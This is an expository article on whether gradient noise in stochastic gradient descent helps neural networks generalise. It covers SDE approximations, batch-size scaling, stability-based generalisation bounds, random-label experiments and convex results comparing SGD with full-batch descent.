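# Does Stochastic Gradient Noise Help Neural Networks Generalise?

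## What gradient noise is and what it could change

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a large set of numbers in the network, its parameters, step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a collection of examples. Each step of SGD uses a small random batch of those examples to estimate the best direction in which to move the parameters. The estimate is slightly off because the batch is only a sample, and researchers call this error "gradient noise".

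Engineers use small batches mainly to save computation, since a rough direction from a hundred examples takes far less work to compute than an exact one from a million. But since the 1990s many researchers have also held that the noise itself is useful, in particular that it helps a network to generalise, which means to do well on examples outside its training data. Others regard the noise as a by-product of saving computation and think that exact gradients would serve just as well if used with the same care. The disagreement is partly about experiments and partly a result of using the word "help" to mean several different things.

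### The update and its noise

Write θ for the parameters and L(θ) for the training loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on average over its N training examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) subtracts a small multiple η of this gradient at every step, and η is the learning rate. SGD does the same with g(θ), the average gradient over a random batch of B examples:

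θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ)

Adding and subtracting the full gradient leaves the update unchanged and splits it in two:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ) − η [g(θₜ) − ∇L(θₜ)]

The term in square brackets is the gradient noise. It has mean zero because every example has the same chance of entering the batch, so the average of g over all possible batches is the full gradient. If the examples are drawn independently, the noise has covariance Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, as McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) set out in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. If no example can appear twice in a batch, its covariance is proportional to 1/B − 1/N instead, and the noise vanishes when the batch is the whole training set.

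In a simple case, a model has one parameter w and four examples with targets 1, 3, 5 and 7. The loss on an example with target y is ½(w − y)², so its gradient is w − y. At w = 8, the four gradients are 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the full gradient is their average, 4.

| Batch size | Possible batch gradients (no repeats) | Mean | Variance, no repeats | Variance, repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
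| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.25 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch descent moves w from 8 to 7.6, while a step on a single example moves it to between 7.3 and 7.9. The last column follows the 1/B rule exactly. The column without repeats falls faster only because the training set is tiny. For a batch of 128 out of 50,000 images, the two formulas differ by about 0.25 per cent.

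The loss in this example is lowest at w = 4. The full gradient is zero there, but the single-example gradients are 3, 1, −1 and −3, with the same variance as before, so SGD with a fixed learning rate never settles. If all four targets were equal, one value of w would fit every example, and there every gradient would be zero and the noise would disappear. Large networks can often fit every training example exactly, which researchers call interpolation, and then the noise fades as the fit improves.

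### Test loss and the shape of the training loss

Researchers estimate performance on new data by holding back some examples from training and computing the loss on them, called the test loss. The generalisation gap is the difference in loss (or accuracy) between new data and the training data. A change in training can improve test performance by lowering the training loss or by narrowing the gap, and most claims about the benefits of noise concern the gap.

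Many proposed explanations concern the shape of the training loss as a function of the parameters. A critical point is where the full gradient is zero. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes the curvature there, and each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is called the sharpness. Near a sharp minimum, the loss rises quickly as the parameters move in the direction of greatest curvature.

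Sharpness also limits the learning rate η. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each full-batch step multiplies the distance from the bottom by |1 − ηλ|, so the distance shrinks only if η is below 2/λ. When the curvature differs between directions, the largest curvature, λmax, sets the limit, and the critical learning rate is 2/λmax. In the four-example problem the curvature is 1, so the limit is 2. At η = 2.1 each step would overshoot the minimum and finish ten per cent further away than it began.

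### Temperature and the differential-equation picture

SGD is awkward to analyse as a long series of random jumps. A common simplification treats it as a continuous motion: a point that slides down the slope of the loss while random kicks jostle it. In symbols this is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), and *A continuous-time analysis of distributed stochastic gradient* (2018) writes it in a form that shows the batch size:

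dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^½ dW

Here W is Brownian motion, a model of continuous random motion, and each SGD step corresponds to a time η. The learning rate and batch size enter the equation only through the ratio η/B. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this ratio the temperature, by analogy with the heat that moves molecules.

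An epoch, one pass through the N training examples, takes N/B steps, so it lasts Nη/B in the equation's time, which is N times the temperature. Two runs with equal temperature and the same number of epochs therefore follow the same equation for the same length of time, and should give similar networks. Under this linear scaling rule, multiplying the batch size and the learning rate by the same factor should change little. Smith and colleagues also derive the rule directly from the updates. If n consecutive steps are short enough that the gradient barely changes, they add up to one step n times as long, whose noise is the sum of n independent terms. The noise in a single step then need not be Gaussian (bell-shaped), because the sum over many steps will be close to Gaussian.

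The four-example problem shows that the ratio η/B predicts the variance of the parameters well only when the learning rate is small. Bach (2026), in *Asymptotic analyses of stochastic gradient descent*, gives an exact formula for SGD on a quadratic loss with noise of constant strength. The starting point gradually stops mattering, and the parameters then fluctuate around the minimum. In the example above, with independent draws, the variance of these fluctuations is 5η/[B(2 − η)]. A learning rate of 0.1 with a batch size of 1 gives 0.26, and doubling both gives 0.28. Raising the learning rate to 1 and the batch size to 10 also keeps η/B, and so the temperature, the same, but the variance rises to 0.5 because the learning rate is no longer small compared with the critical value of 2.

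The SDE picture assumes small steps, a training set much larger than the batch, and gradients of individual examples that are independent and not heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are too rare to dominate the sum. Real training meets these assumptions only imperfectly. Earlier proofs that the SDE stays close to SGD covered only unrealistically small learning rates. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a way to check the approximation at ordinary learning rates. Their procedure divides SGD's step size by some factor and amplifies the noise in each step to compensate. A factor of 1 gives plain SGD, and as the factor grows, the path provably approaches that of the SDE. On standard image-recognition networks, test accuracy stayed the same as the factor grew. They also found that the approximation breaks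 down when learning rates and batches are large.

Researchers disagree about whether gradient noise has heavy tails. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports strongly non-Gaussian, heavy-tailed noise in every configuration tested, and larger batches hardly changed that. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* instead reports finite variance and evidence that the noise is Gaussian. Li and colleagues proved that the measurement behind the heavy-tail finding can classify a Gaussian distribution as non-Gaussian. They also ran a more direct test by replacing SGD's noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Both versions reached about 89% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. So even if SGD's noise is heavy-tailed, that network did not need the heavy tails to generalise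 as well as it did.

A more serious limitation is that SDE models can get the time to escape from a minimum wrong. In the mid-1990s, Heskes's *On Fokker-Planck approximations of on-line learning processes* compared learning from single random examples with full-batch learning plus artificial noise of the same mean and covariance. The diffusion model is the same for both, yet their average escape times drew further apart as the learning rate fell. The guarantees for the SDE cover a fixed stretch of time, while escape times grow exponentially as the steps get smaller, so the guarantees don't extend to rare escapes. Any explanation of generalisation that relies on escape times computed from an SDE has this problem.

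The ratio η/B is also specific to plain SGD. With momentum, a variant that adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step, the ratio becomes η/((1 − m)B), where m is the momentum coefficient. For Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a different rule, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size. It seems best to treat these equations as simplifications that aid intuition, as *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) does. Bach similarly warns that the results hold for small steps, while practitioners want large ones.

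### Noise-dominated and curvature-dominated training

The temperature and the critical learning rate divide training into two regimes. With small batches, noise limits the useful step size. The best learning rate is well below 2/λmax and rises in proportion to the batch size, as the linear scaling rule predicts. Smith and colleagues call this regime noise-dominated. As the batch grows, the best learning rate eventually reaches the critical value and can rise no further. Training is then curvature-dominated, and further increases in batch size lower the temperature.

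In their 2020 experiments training a Wide-ResNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, the changeover for SGD without momentum was surprisingly abrupt and came at a batch size of about 512. For a small language model, by contrast, the best learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size, possibly because consecutive batches of text are not independent.

Comparing a batch size of 64 with one of 256 may not show whether noise helps, because a well-tuned learning rate will restore the original temperature. A fair test needs batches so large that curvature limits the learning rate and no stable value can restore the lost noise.

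### Speed, test performance and necessity

Step for step, noise is usually thought to slow training rather than help by speeding it up. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that, with the best learning rate for the batch size B, a single step can lower the loss by the noiseless improvement divided by 1 + S/B. Here S, the noise scale, is the ratio of the gradient's variance to its squared size, with both weighted by curvature. In the four-example problem at w = 8, S is 5/16, and a batch of one achieves 76% of the noiseless improvement. At w = 4.5, the full gradient has shrunk to 0.5, S has risen to 20, and a batch of one achieves about 5%. They also found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls in real networks.

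Small batches still save computation, because a step on a tenth of the data requires a tenth as much. Increasing the batch size reduces the number of steps but increases the number of examples processed. At what McCandlish and colleagues call the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples. All of this concerns the computation needed to estimate the gradient, and it would hold even if noise had no effect on the kind of solution that training reaches. At a saddle point or on a plateau, however, the full gradient is nearly zero, and a random push from the noise may itself save a great deal of time.

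A separate claim is that noise improves test performance at equal training effort. If two runs both have a fair chance to fit the training data, the noisier one should do better on new data. This could be true even where noise slows training at every step.

The strongest claim is that noise is necessary, meaning that no training procedure could generalise as well without it. A single noiseless procedure that generalised as well would refute this. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) set out to build one in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, using explicit penalty terms to replace whatever the noise contributes. Either result would leave open whether noise helps in ordinary training, since it could help there even if something else can replace it.

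### Equal effort in steps or in epochs

"Equal training effort" can mean different things, and the choice between them can reverse the result. An epoch budget gives every run the same number of passes over the data, while a step budget gives every run the same number of updates. Researchers sometimes set no limit and train until test accuracy stops improving.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With a budget of 200 epochs, a batch size of 1,024 allows about 9,765 updates and a batch size of 16,384 only about 610. To keep up, the larger batch would need steps sixteen times as long, which may require a learning rate above the critical value. It can then finish with a higher training loss, and a worse test result may only reflect unfinished training. In 2020, Smith and colleagues found that very large batches did worse on both the training and test sets under an epoch budget. They therefore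 concluded that an epoch budget cannot show whether noise aids generalisation.

Under a step budget of 9,765 updates, the larger batch makes about 3,200 passes over the data instead of 200, using sixteen times the computation. Each of its steps is more accurate, so it should reach a lower training loss. If better fitting is all that matters, its test accuracy should also rise, and the comparison now favours large batches. If noise helps generalisation, test accuracy should fall at some batch size even though the training loss is still low. A step budget is therefore the more informative test, but it isn't neutral, because sixteen times as many passes also give the large batch sixteen times as many chances to memorise each image. A careful experimenter will therefore give the large batch some shorter runs too. Each batch size also needs its own search for a good learning rate under either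 budget.

### Where the belief came from

The early argument for gradient noise was that it can move a network out of poor local minima, which Orr and Leen called "widely recognized" in 1992. A few years later Heskes, in *Stochastics of on-line backpropagation*, gave a reason why this noise might be better than artificial noise. He trained a very small network on five patterns, a problem with deep local minima, and started it in a minimum where it classified four of the five correctly. The noise was strong there because the misclassified pattern kept producing large gradients, and weak at the best minima, where the network fitted every pattern. Bad minima were therefore easier to leave than good ones, and learning from single random patterns reached a lower error sooner than full-batch learning with artificial noise of constant strength.

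That experiment measured error on the five training patterns, so it supports a claim about optimisation. Smith and colleagues trace the claim about new data to a 1993 chapter by Heskes and Bert Kappen and to *Efficient Backprop*, a guide to practical tricks by Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Genevieve Orr and Klaus-Robert Müller that followed a 1996 workshop talk. Researchers were slow to agree. According to Geiping and colleagues, they were still debating the advantages of SGD in 2003, and much of the debate was about efficiency. In 2012 Schaul, Zhang and LeCun mentioned almost in passing, in *Decoupling the Data Geometry from the Parameter Geometry for Stochastic Gradients*, that SGD sometimes generalises significantly better than batch gradient descent.

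Interest in the subject revived when processors became powerful enough to make very large batches attractive. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues reported that networks trained with large batches did worse on test data and ended in sharper minima, and they attributed the difference to the weaker noise. They called the drop in test accuracy from small-batch to large-batch training the "generalization gap", and much of the later literature on batch size does the same. The term usually means the difference between training and test accuracy, which can be the same for both batch sizes even when large-batch training gives much lower test accuracy.

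## How stability limits the influence of one example

If replacing any one training example would barely change the trained model, the model cannot depend much on the peculiarities of single examples, so it should do about as well on new data as on the training data. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) uses this idea to prove that SGD generalises if its steps are small enough and it does not take too many of them. The proof is a prominent theoretical argument for SGD, but it is less clear that it is an argument for gradient noise, because a large part of it works just as well for full-batch training.

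### From one replaced example to the generalisation gap

Hardt and colleagues adapted a definition that Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced in 2002. Take two training sets, S and S′, each with N examples, that are identical except for one example. Train on both, and compare the losses of the two trained models on some example z. The training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if the expected difference in loss is at most ε for every such pair of training sets and every z. The expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order in which SGD draws examples. (The stability of a minimum under SGD, which comes up later with flat minima, is a different idea with a similar name.)

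An algorithm that returns the same parameters for any training data has ε = 0. One that stores every training label and guesses on all other inputs has a large ε, because its loss on an example rises sharply when that example is removed from the training set.

A small ε guarantees a small expected generalisation gap. Let S be a training set and z′ an extra example from the same source. The model trained on S has not been trained on z′, so its expected loss on z′ is its expected loss on new data. Now suppose we replace one example in S with z′ and train a second model. Since every example comes from the same source, the second model's expected loss on z′ equals its expected training loss. The two training sets differ in only one example, so the two expected losses on z′ differ by at most ε. The expected gap is therefore at most ε.

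The stability guarantee covers only the gap between training and test loss. An algorithm that ignores its data has no gap but is useless, so a stable algorithm must also reach a low training loss to be good.

### Two runs with the same random draws

To bound ε for SGD, Hardt and colleagues first assumed that the loss on each example is convex, meaning that its curvature is never negative. They also assumed that each loss is "L-Lipschitz", meaning that its gradient is never longer than some number L, and "β-smooth", meaning that its curvature never exceeds some number β.

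Run SGD on S and on S′ from the same starting point, one example per step, and give both runs the same random indices. If one run draws example number 17 at step 40, so does the other. The distance δ between their parameters starts at zero, and there are two ways a step can affect it:

- With probability 1 − 1/N, the step draws an example that both training sets contain. On a convex loss with a learning rate of at most 2/β, this cannot push the runs further apart. On a quadratic loss, for instance, the distance changes by the factor |1 − ηλ| from the previous section, which is at most 1 here.
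- With probability 1/N, the step draws the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.

Putting the two cases together gives

E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ E[δₜ] + 2ηₜL/N

The loss on any example changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L therefore gives the convex bound:

ε ≤ (2L²/N) × (sum of the step sizes)

Suppose that L = 1, the learning rate is 0.01, and SGD takes 500,000 single-example steps on 50,000 examples, which is ten passes over the data. The step sizes add up to 5,000, and the bound is 2 × 5,000/50,000 = 0.2. For a loss between 0 and 1, this is loose but informative. After a hundred passes the bound would be 2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound is also sensitive to L, since it is proportional to L squared.

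The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so it can apply to models with far more parameters than training examples. It allows repeated passes over the data, whereas classical guarantees for SGD on new data required a fresh example at every step. Hardt and colleagues also bounded the excess loss on new data by combining stability with a standard result about how fast SGD lowers the training loss. With a suitable step size, this bound is √3 times the classical one after a single pass and approaches √2 times it as training continues.

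If the curvature is at least some positive number γ everywhere, as it can be when the loss includes a penalty on large parameters, shared steps move the two runs closer together. The bound is then 2L²/(γN), however long training lasts.

### Non-convex losses and the delay before the first draw

The losses of neural networks are not convex. Where the curvature is negative, even a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + ηβ. With a constant learning rate, these factors can compound to roughly exp(ηβT) after T steps, which is e^5,000 in the example above with β = 1. Exponential growth cannot be ruled out without further assumptions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed losses on which the distance does grow exponentially at a constant learning rate.

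Hardt and colleagues therefore let the learning rate fall at least as fast as c/t, where t is the step number and c is a constant. The sum of the step sizes then grows only like log T, and the compounded factor grows like T^(βc).

They also used the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD first draws the example that differs. The probability that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/N. If it does happen, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the damage is at most 1. If it does not, the runs start to separate only after step t₀, when the learning rate is already small. This gives

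ε ≤ t₀/N + [2L²/(β(N − 1))] × (T/t₀)^(βc)

for any choice of t₀. The best choice makes the bound proportional to T^(βc/(βc+1))/N. For L = β = c = 1 and the same N and T as before, the best t₀ is about 1,000. Each of the two terms is then about 0.02, and the bound is 0.04.

The 2021 tightness analysis sharpened this result. Ignoring constant factors, the improved bound is (T/N)^(βc)/N, where T/N is the number of passes. The analysis found no similar room for improvement in the convex case, where some smooth losses do become less stable in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. According to the analysis, this steady loss of stability is uncommon in practice.

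### What the 2016 experiments measured

Hardt and colleagues also tested stability directly, on image networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs) and on a recurrent network for English text. They removed a random example from the training set, then made a copy in which that example replaced another. They trained the same network on both versions with the same random seed and recorded the distance between the two networks' weights every 100 updates.

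Halving the learning rate roughly halved the generalisation gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. The distance between the weights grew more slowly than linearly, even with a constant step size, for which the theory allows exponential growth. The distance and the gap tended to rise together. On ImageNet, the weights diverged considerably less when the replaced example came at the end of each pass than when it came at the beginning, as expected from the argument about delay.

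These experiments support a link between the total length of the steps and the gap. They don't show what role noise plays, because none of them compared small batches with full-batch training. A smaller gap can also come with worse test accuracy if the network fits the training data less well. For example, in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with several learning-rate schedules. The network trained faster and reached better test accuracy with steps that shrank like 1/√t than with steps that shrank like 1/t, although of these two schedules the older non-convex theorem covers only 1/t.

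### Full-batch descent satisfies the same convex bound

If the convex argument depended on noise, it should fail for full-batch GD. It doesn't. A full-batch step moves the parameters to the average of the N points that the N single-example steps would reach. When full-batch GD runs on S and S′, N − 1 of those single-example steps are the same for both runs, and none of them increases the distance. The remaining one can add up to 2ηL, but it counts for only 1/N of the average. So

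δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + 2ηₜL/N

This is the same recursion as for SGD, except that it holds at every step and not just on average. It leads to the same bound, (2L²/N) times the sum of the step sizes, so 500,000 full-batch steps of 0.01 again give 0.2. Full-batch GD uses the replaced example at every step, but with less weight than SGD gives it when it is sampled. The example's average weight per step is 1/N for any batch size B, since it has a B/N chance of entering a batch and a weight of 1/B once it is there.

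The four-example problem from the previous section shows the same thing. Suppose the target 7 is changed to 9 and the learning rate is 0.1. Under SGD, drawing an unchanged example multiplies the distance between the two runs by 0.9, and drawing the changed example multiplies it by 0.9 and adds 0.2. The changed example is drawn a quarter of the time, so each step multiplies the expected distance by 0.9 and adds 0.05. Full-batch GD changes the actual distance in the same way, without randomness. Both distances approach 0.5, the difference between the two minima.

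In *Select without Fear*, Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias (2023) extended the convex bound to every way of choosing batches that does not depend on the data, whether random or fixed, and to batches of any size from one example to the full training set. They also proved a lower bound on the worst-case gap that is a quarter of the upper bound and applies to all these methods. For smooth convex losses, then, stochastic training has no advantage in the worst-case gap. SGD may still do better on particular problems, and it provably does on some convex problems outside this smooth setting, as the next section explains.

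SGD does need less computation. Hardt and colleagues estimated that full-batch GD can reach an error of order 1/√N with about N^1.5 gradient computations, while SGD needs about N. For 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is 11 million for GD and 50,000 for SGD. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) gives bounds of the same order for both methods on the excess test loss of networks with few layers, and SGD again requires less computation.

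### Where small batches do improve the bound

The non-convex case is different because full-batch GD uses the replaced example from the first step, when the learning rate is largest and the example's effect has the most steps left to compound. Unrolling the same recursion from step one gives the figures for full-batch GD below. All the figures assume 50,000 examples, 500,000 steps and L = β = 1.

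| Loss and step size | Bound for SGD, one example per step | Bound for full-batch GD |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, constant 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Non-convex, 1/(2t) | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Non-convex, 1/t | 0.04 | 20 |

The non-convex rows concern losses between 0 and 1, so a bound of 20 guarantees nothing. With steps half as long, both methods have a useful guarantee, and SGD's is about seven times tighter. Hardt and colleagues wrote that they could not prove any reasonable stability for full-batch GD on non-convex losses. That looks too pessimistic for small c, because Nikolakakis and colleagues have since published a bound of order T^(βc)/N that covers full-batch GD when c is below 1/β.

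The size of the advantage also depends on whether the number of updates or the number of passes through the data is fixed. With batches of 100, the replaced example tends to appear a hundred times sooner. For steps of 1/t and a fixed 500,000 updates, the same calculation then gives SGD a bound of 0.4, up from 0.04. If the number of passes is fixed at ten instead, the larger batches allow only 5,000 updates and the bound is 0.04 again. Moderately larger batches therefore weaken the guarantee when the number of updates is fixed, but not when the number of passes is.

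The delay exists because each step uses only a few examples, so a fixed order would postpone the typical example just as well as a random one. But a fixed order breaks uniform stability. Nikolakakis and colleagues considered a linear loss and a method that goes through the examples in the same order in every pass, with its largest step first. If the example that differs comes first, the two runs separate by a fixed amount in every pass, however large the training set is. Uniform stability depends on the worst pair of training sets, so ε does not shrink as N grows. The generalisation gap still shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because most examples come later in the order.

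A worse upper bound for full-batch GD does not prove that it generalises worse. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (Charles and Papailiopoulos, 2017) provides some evidence of a real difference. It shows that SGD is stable and full-batch GD is not on some simple networks with several local minima. Near the ridge between two valleys, changing one training example can alter the full gradient slightly and send full-batch GD into a different valley. But the paper also shows that the two methods have comparable stability under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum and so rules out poor critical points. SGD's advantage in stability therefore seems to depend on the shape of the loss.

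### The same algorithm fits random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) raised a more damaging objection within a year. Two of the three people who wrote the stability proof also helped to write this paper. The researchers replaced the labels of the training images with random ones and trained standard networks on them with unchanged settings. The networks still fitted the labels, which had no relation to the images.

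| Network and labels (CIFAR-10, no explicit regularisation) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three-layer fully connected network, true labels | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer fully connected network, random labels | 100% | 10.48% |

A larger Inception network trained on ImageNet with random labels reached 95.2% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the network still fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

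Uniform stability is defined by the worst case over all training sets, including those with random labels. The small Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points on random labels. Its ε under this training procedure must therefore be about 0.9 or more, measured by classification error. The same ε applies to the true labels, where the gap is only 14 points, so it cannot explain why that gap is small.

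These results are consistent with the theorem, because its bound is too weak to be useful over the many passes that these networks needed. But they undermine the slogan in the title *Train faster, generalize better*, since random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor while the gap grew enormously. They also show that the noise in SGD does not by itself keep the gap small. Anyone who argues that noise helps has to explain how it interacts with the data.

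Hardt and Recht accepted the point in their textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), which states that results based on uniform stability "ultimately cannot explain" how large deep models generalise. The wider question of why these models generalise is still open. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the random-label results as a challenge to the view that large networks generalise because training effectively restricts them to simple functions.

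### Stability that depends on the data

The natural reply is to stop asking for the worst case. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, averaged over training sets drawn from the actual source of the data, and they let the bound depend on where training starts. For convex losses and steps of size c/√t, their bound is of order

√(c(R₁ − R*)) × T^¼/N + cσ√T/N

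Here R₁ is the expected loss on new data at the starting point, R* is the lowest such loss that any parameters can achieve, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of single-example gradients. A starting point with low expected loss makes the first term small. In the non-convex bound, a quantity that depends on the curvature near the starting point replaces the worst-case curvature β. Training that begins in a flatter region with a lower loss has a tighter guarantee.

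The stability argument began as a defence of SGD, but both data-dependent bounds loosen as the gradient noise σ grows. In the convex case, a large enough σ removes the improvement over the worst-case bound.

Kuzborskij and Lampert checked the non-convex bound on a small network with about 18,000 parameters, trained on MNIST. The bound was roughly ten times tighter than the worst-case bound, and tighter still when training started from partly trained weights. The comparison is only indicative, because the experiment did not meet a condition of their theorem. They estimated β at about 1,692 from the largest curvature they observed in training. The theorem then requires c to be below 0.0006, but the experiment used 0.001.

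The theorem also covers only a single pass over the data. Networks need many passes to memorise random labels, so the theorem does not answer the objection for the kind of training in which it arises. It does show that stability can in principle distinguish an easy dataset from a hard one, which uniform stability cannot do.

### Assumptions that real networks break

Convexity is the most obvious assumption to fail, but the others also cause problems. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The slope jumps at zero, so the loss is not β-smooth for any β. Where L and β can be estimated, they may be very large. L was about 79 in Kuzborskij and Lampert's small network, so L² was over 6,000. Even if the loss had been convex, the convex theorem would have allowed a learning rate of only about 0.001. By comparison,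 Zhang and colleagues trained their small Inception network with an initial rate of 0.1.

Two results from 2026 remove some of the assumptions. The first concerns momentum, which Hardt and colleagues suspected might speed up training but worsen generalisation. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved that the harm is limited for smooth convex losses. They used a weaker notion of stability from Lei and Ying's *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), which averages the squared distance between the two trained models over random datasets. Their bound replaces the assumed limit L on the gradients with the training losses during the run, so it tightens as the model fits the data better.

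With a momentum coefficient of m, the bound on the distance is larger than for plain SGD by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − m)^1.5, which is about 32 at the common value of m = 0.9. The theorem also requires smaller steps as m grows. For the standard form of momentum, the largest permitted learning rate at m = 0.9 is about 0.0025/L, where L is the smoothness constant, compared with 1/(3L) for plain SGD.

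Attia and Koren had earlier shown that full-batch gradient descent with Nesterov momentum can become unstable exponentially fast, even on a smooth convex loss. Lei and colleagues point out that their own result uses a different notion of stability as well as random batches, so comparing the two results does not show whether noise prevents the instability.

The other 2026 result does not assume convexity and relaxes the requirement for steps of size c/t. Ma and colleagues studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number k multiplies the output by k^H for some fixed H. Many networks with rectified linear units have this property if they have no bias terms, and adding normalisation layers can set H to a chosen value. The sign of the output, and so the predicted class, depends only on the direction of the weight vector w, so stability depends on how far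 each step turns that vector. The effective step size is η × ‖w‖^(H−2), where ‖w‖ is the vector's length. For H = 3 the effective step is proportional to the length, so if the weights shrink during training, actual steps of order 1/√t can have the effect of steps of order 1/t. The earlier argument about delay then applies to the direction of the weights. The proof also allows for the jumps in slope that rectified linear units cause, as long as the loss is close to a smooth one.

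This allows more realistic learning rates and several passes over the data, but the number of passes is still limited. Even in the best case, the constants in the theorem require the number of steps to grow more slowly than N^1.25. The theorem also assumes that the labels are noisy and that the training loss never falls below half the lowest loss achievable on new data. Without some such condition, the gap could not shrink to zero, because a model that fits noisy training labels more closely than any model can fit new ones must do worse on new data. The condition rules out interpolation, so the theorem does not cover networks that fit noisy or random labels exactly, like those of Zhang and colleagues.

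## Convex problems where stochastic steps provably beat full-batch steps

SGD and full-batch GD have the same worst-case generalisation gap on the smooth convex losses of the previous section, but not when the loss can have kinks, where its slope jumps. On some convex losses with kinks, one pass of SGD provably does well on new data, while full-batch GD fails badly after the same number of steps. SGD's advantage seems to come from using fresh data at each step rather than from gradient noise.

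### One pass of SGD and the true risk

The theorems are set in stochastic convex optimisation, a simple mathematical model of learning. A learner receives N examples drawn independently from an unknown source and must choose a parameter vector w of length at most 1. The loss on each example is convex and L-Lipschitz in w but may have kinks. The true risk F(w) is the expected loss on a new example. The excess risk of w is F(w) − F(w*), where w* is an allowed vector with the lowest true risk.

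One pass of SGD uses each example exactly once. When an example arrives, the current parameters do not yet depend on it, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true risk. The classical proof follows the squared distance to w*. If gₜ is the gradient at step t,

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − w*) + η²L²

On average over the fresh example, gₜ equals ∇F(wₜ), and convexity makes ∇F(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*) at least as large as the excess risk at wₜ. A high excess risk therefore pulls the parameters towards w*. The squared distance starts at 1 at most and cannot fall below zero, so adding up T steps gives

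average excess risk ≤ 1/(2ηT) + ηL²/2

With L = 1, T = N and η = 1/√N, the right-hand side is 1/√N. SGD outputs the average of the points it visits, and by convexity the loss at this point is at most the average loss of the visited points, so the same bound applies to the output. For 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.01. No method has a better worst-case guarantee, apart from constant factors.

Small batches help in this proof because they allow more steps on fresh data, not because they add noise. Noise makes the gradients longer on average, which can only increase the last term. Batches of 100 fresh examples would be less noisy and just as unbiased, but 10,000 examples would then allow only 100 steps, and the same argument would give a weaker guarantee of 0.1.

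### How much longer full-batch descent must run

For full-batch GD, the same proof shows only that the training loss comes within about 1/√N of its minimum after N steps. It doesn't bound the true risk because the parameters depend on all N examples after the first step, so the full gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true risk.

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, proved that GD can then overfit badly. For any learning rate η and number of steps T, they constructed a convex problem on which the excess risk of GD is at least of order

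η√T + 1/(ηT)

up to a constant ceiling. The first term comes from overfitting and the second from stopping too soon. With the usual choice of η = 1/√T, the first term is 1, however long training lasts. To bring both terms down to ε, η must be at most ε/√T and at least 1/(εT), which is possible only if T is at least 1/ε⁴. SGD needs about 1/ε² steps. Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar had already shown that 1/ε⁴ steps are enough for GD with a tiny learning rate of about ε³, so the result is tight.

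For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the worst cases compare as follows:

| Method | Steps | Single-example gradients | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of SGD | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Full-batch GD, best learning rate | 10,000 | 100 million | 0.1 |
| Full-batch GD, best learning rate | 100 million | 1 trillion | 0.01 |

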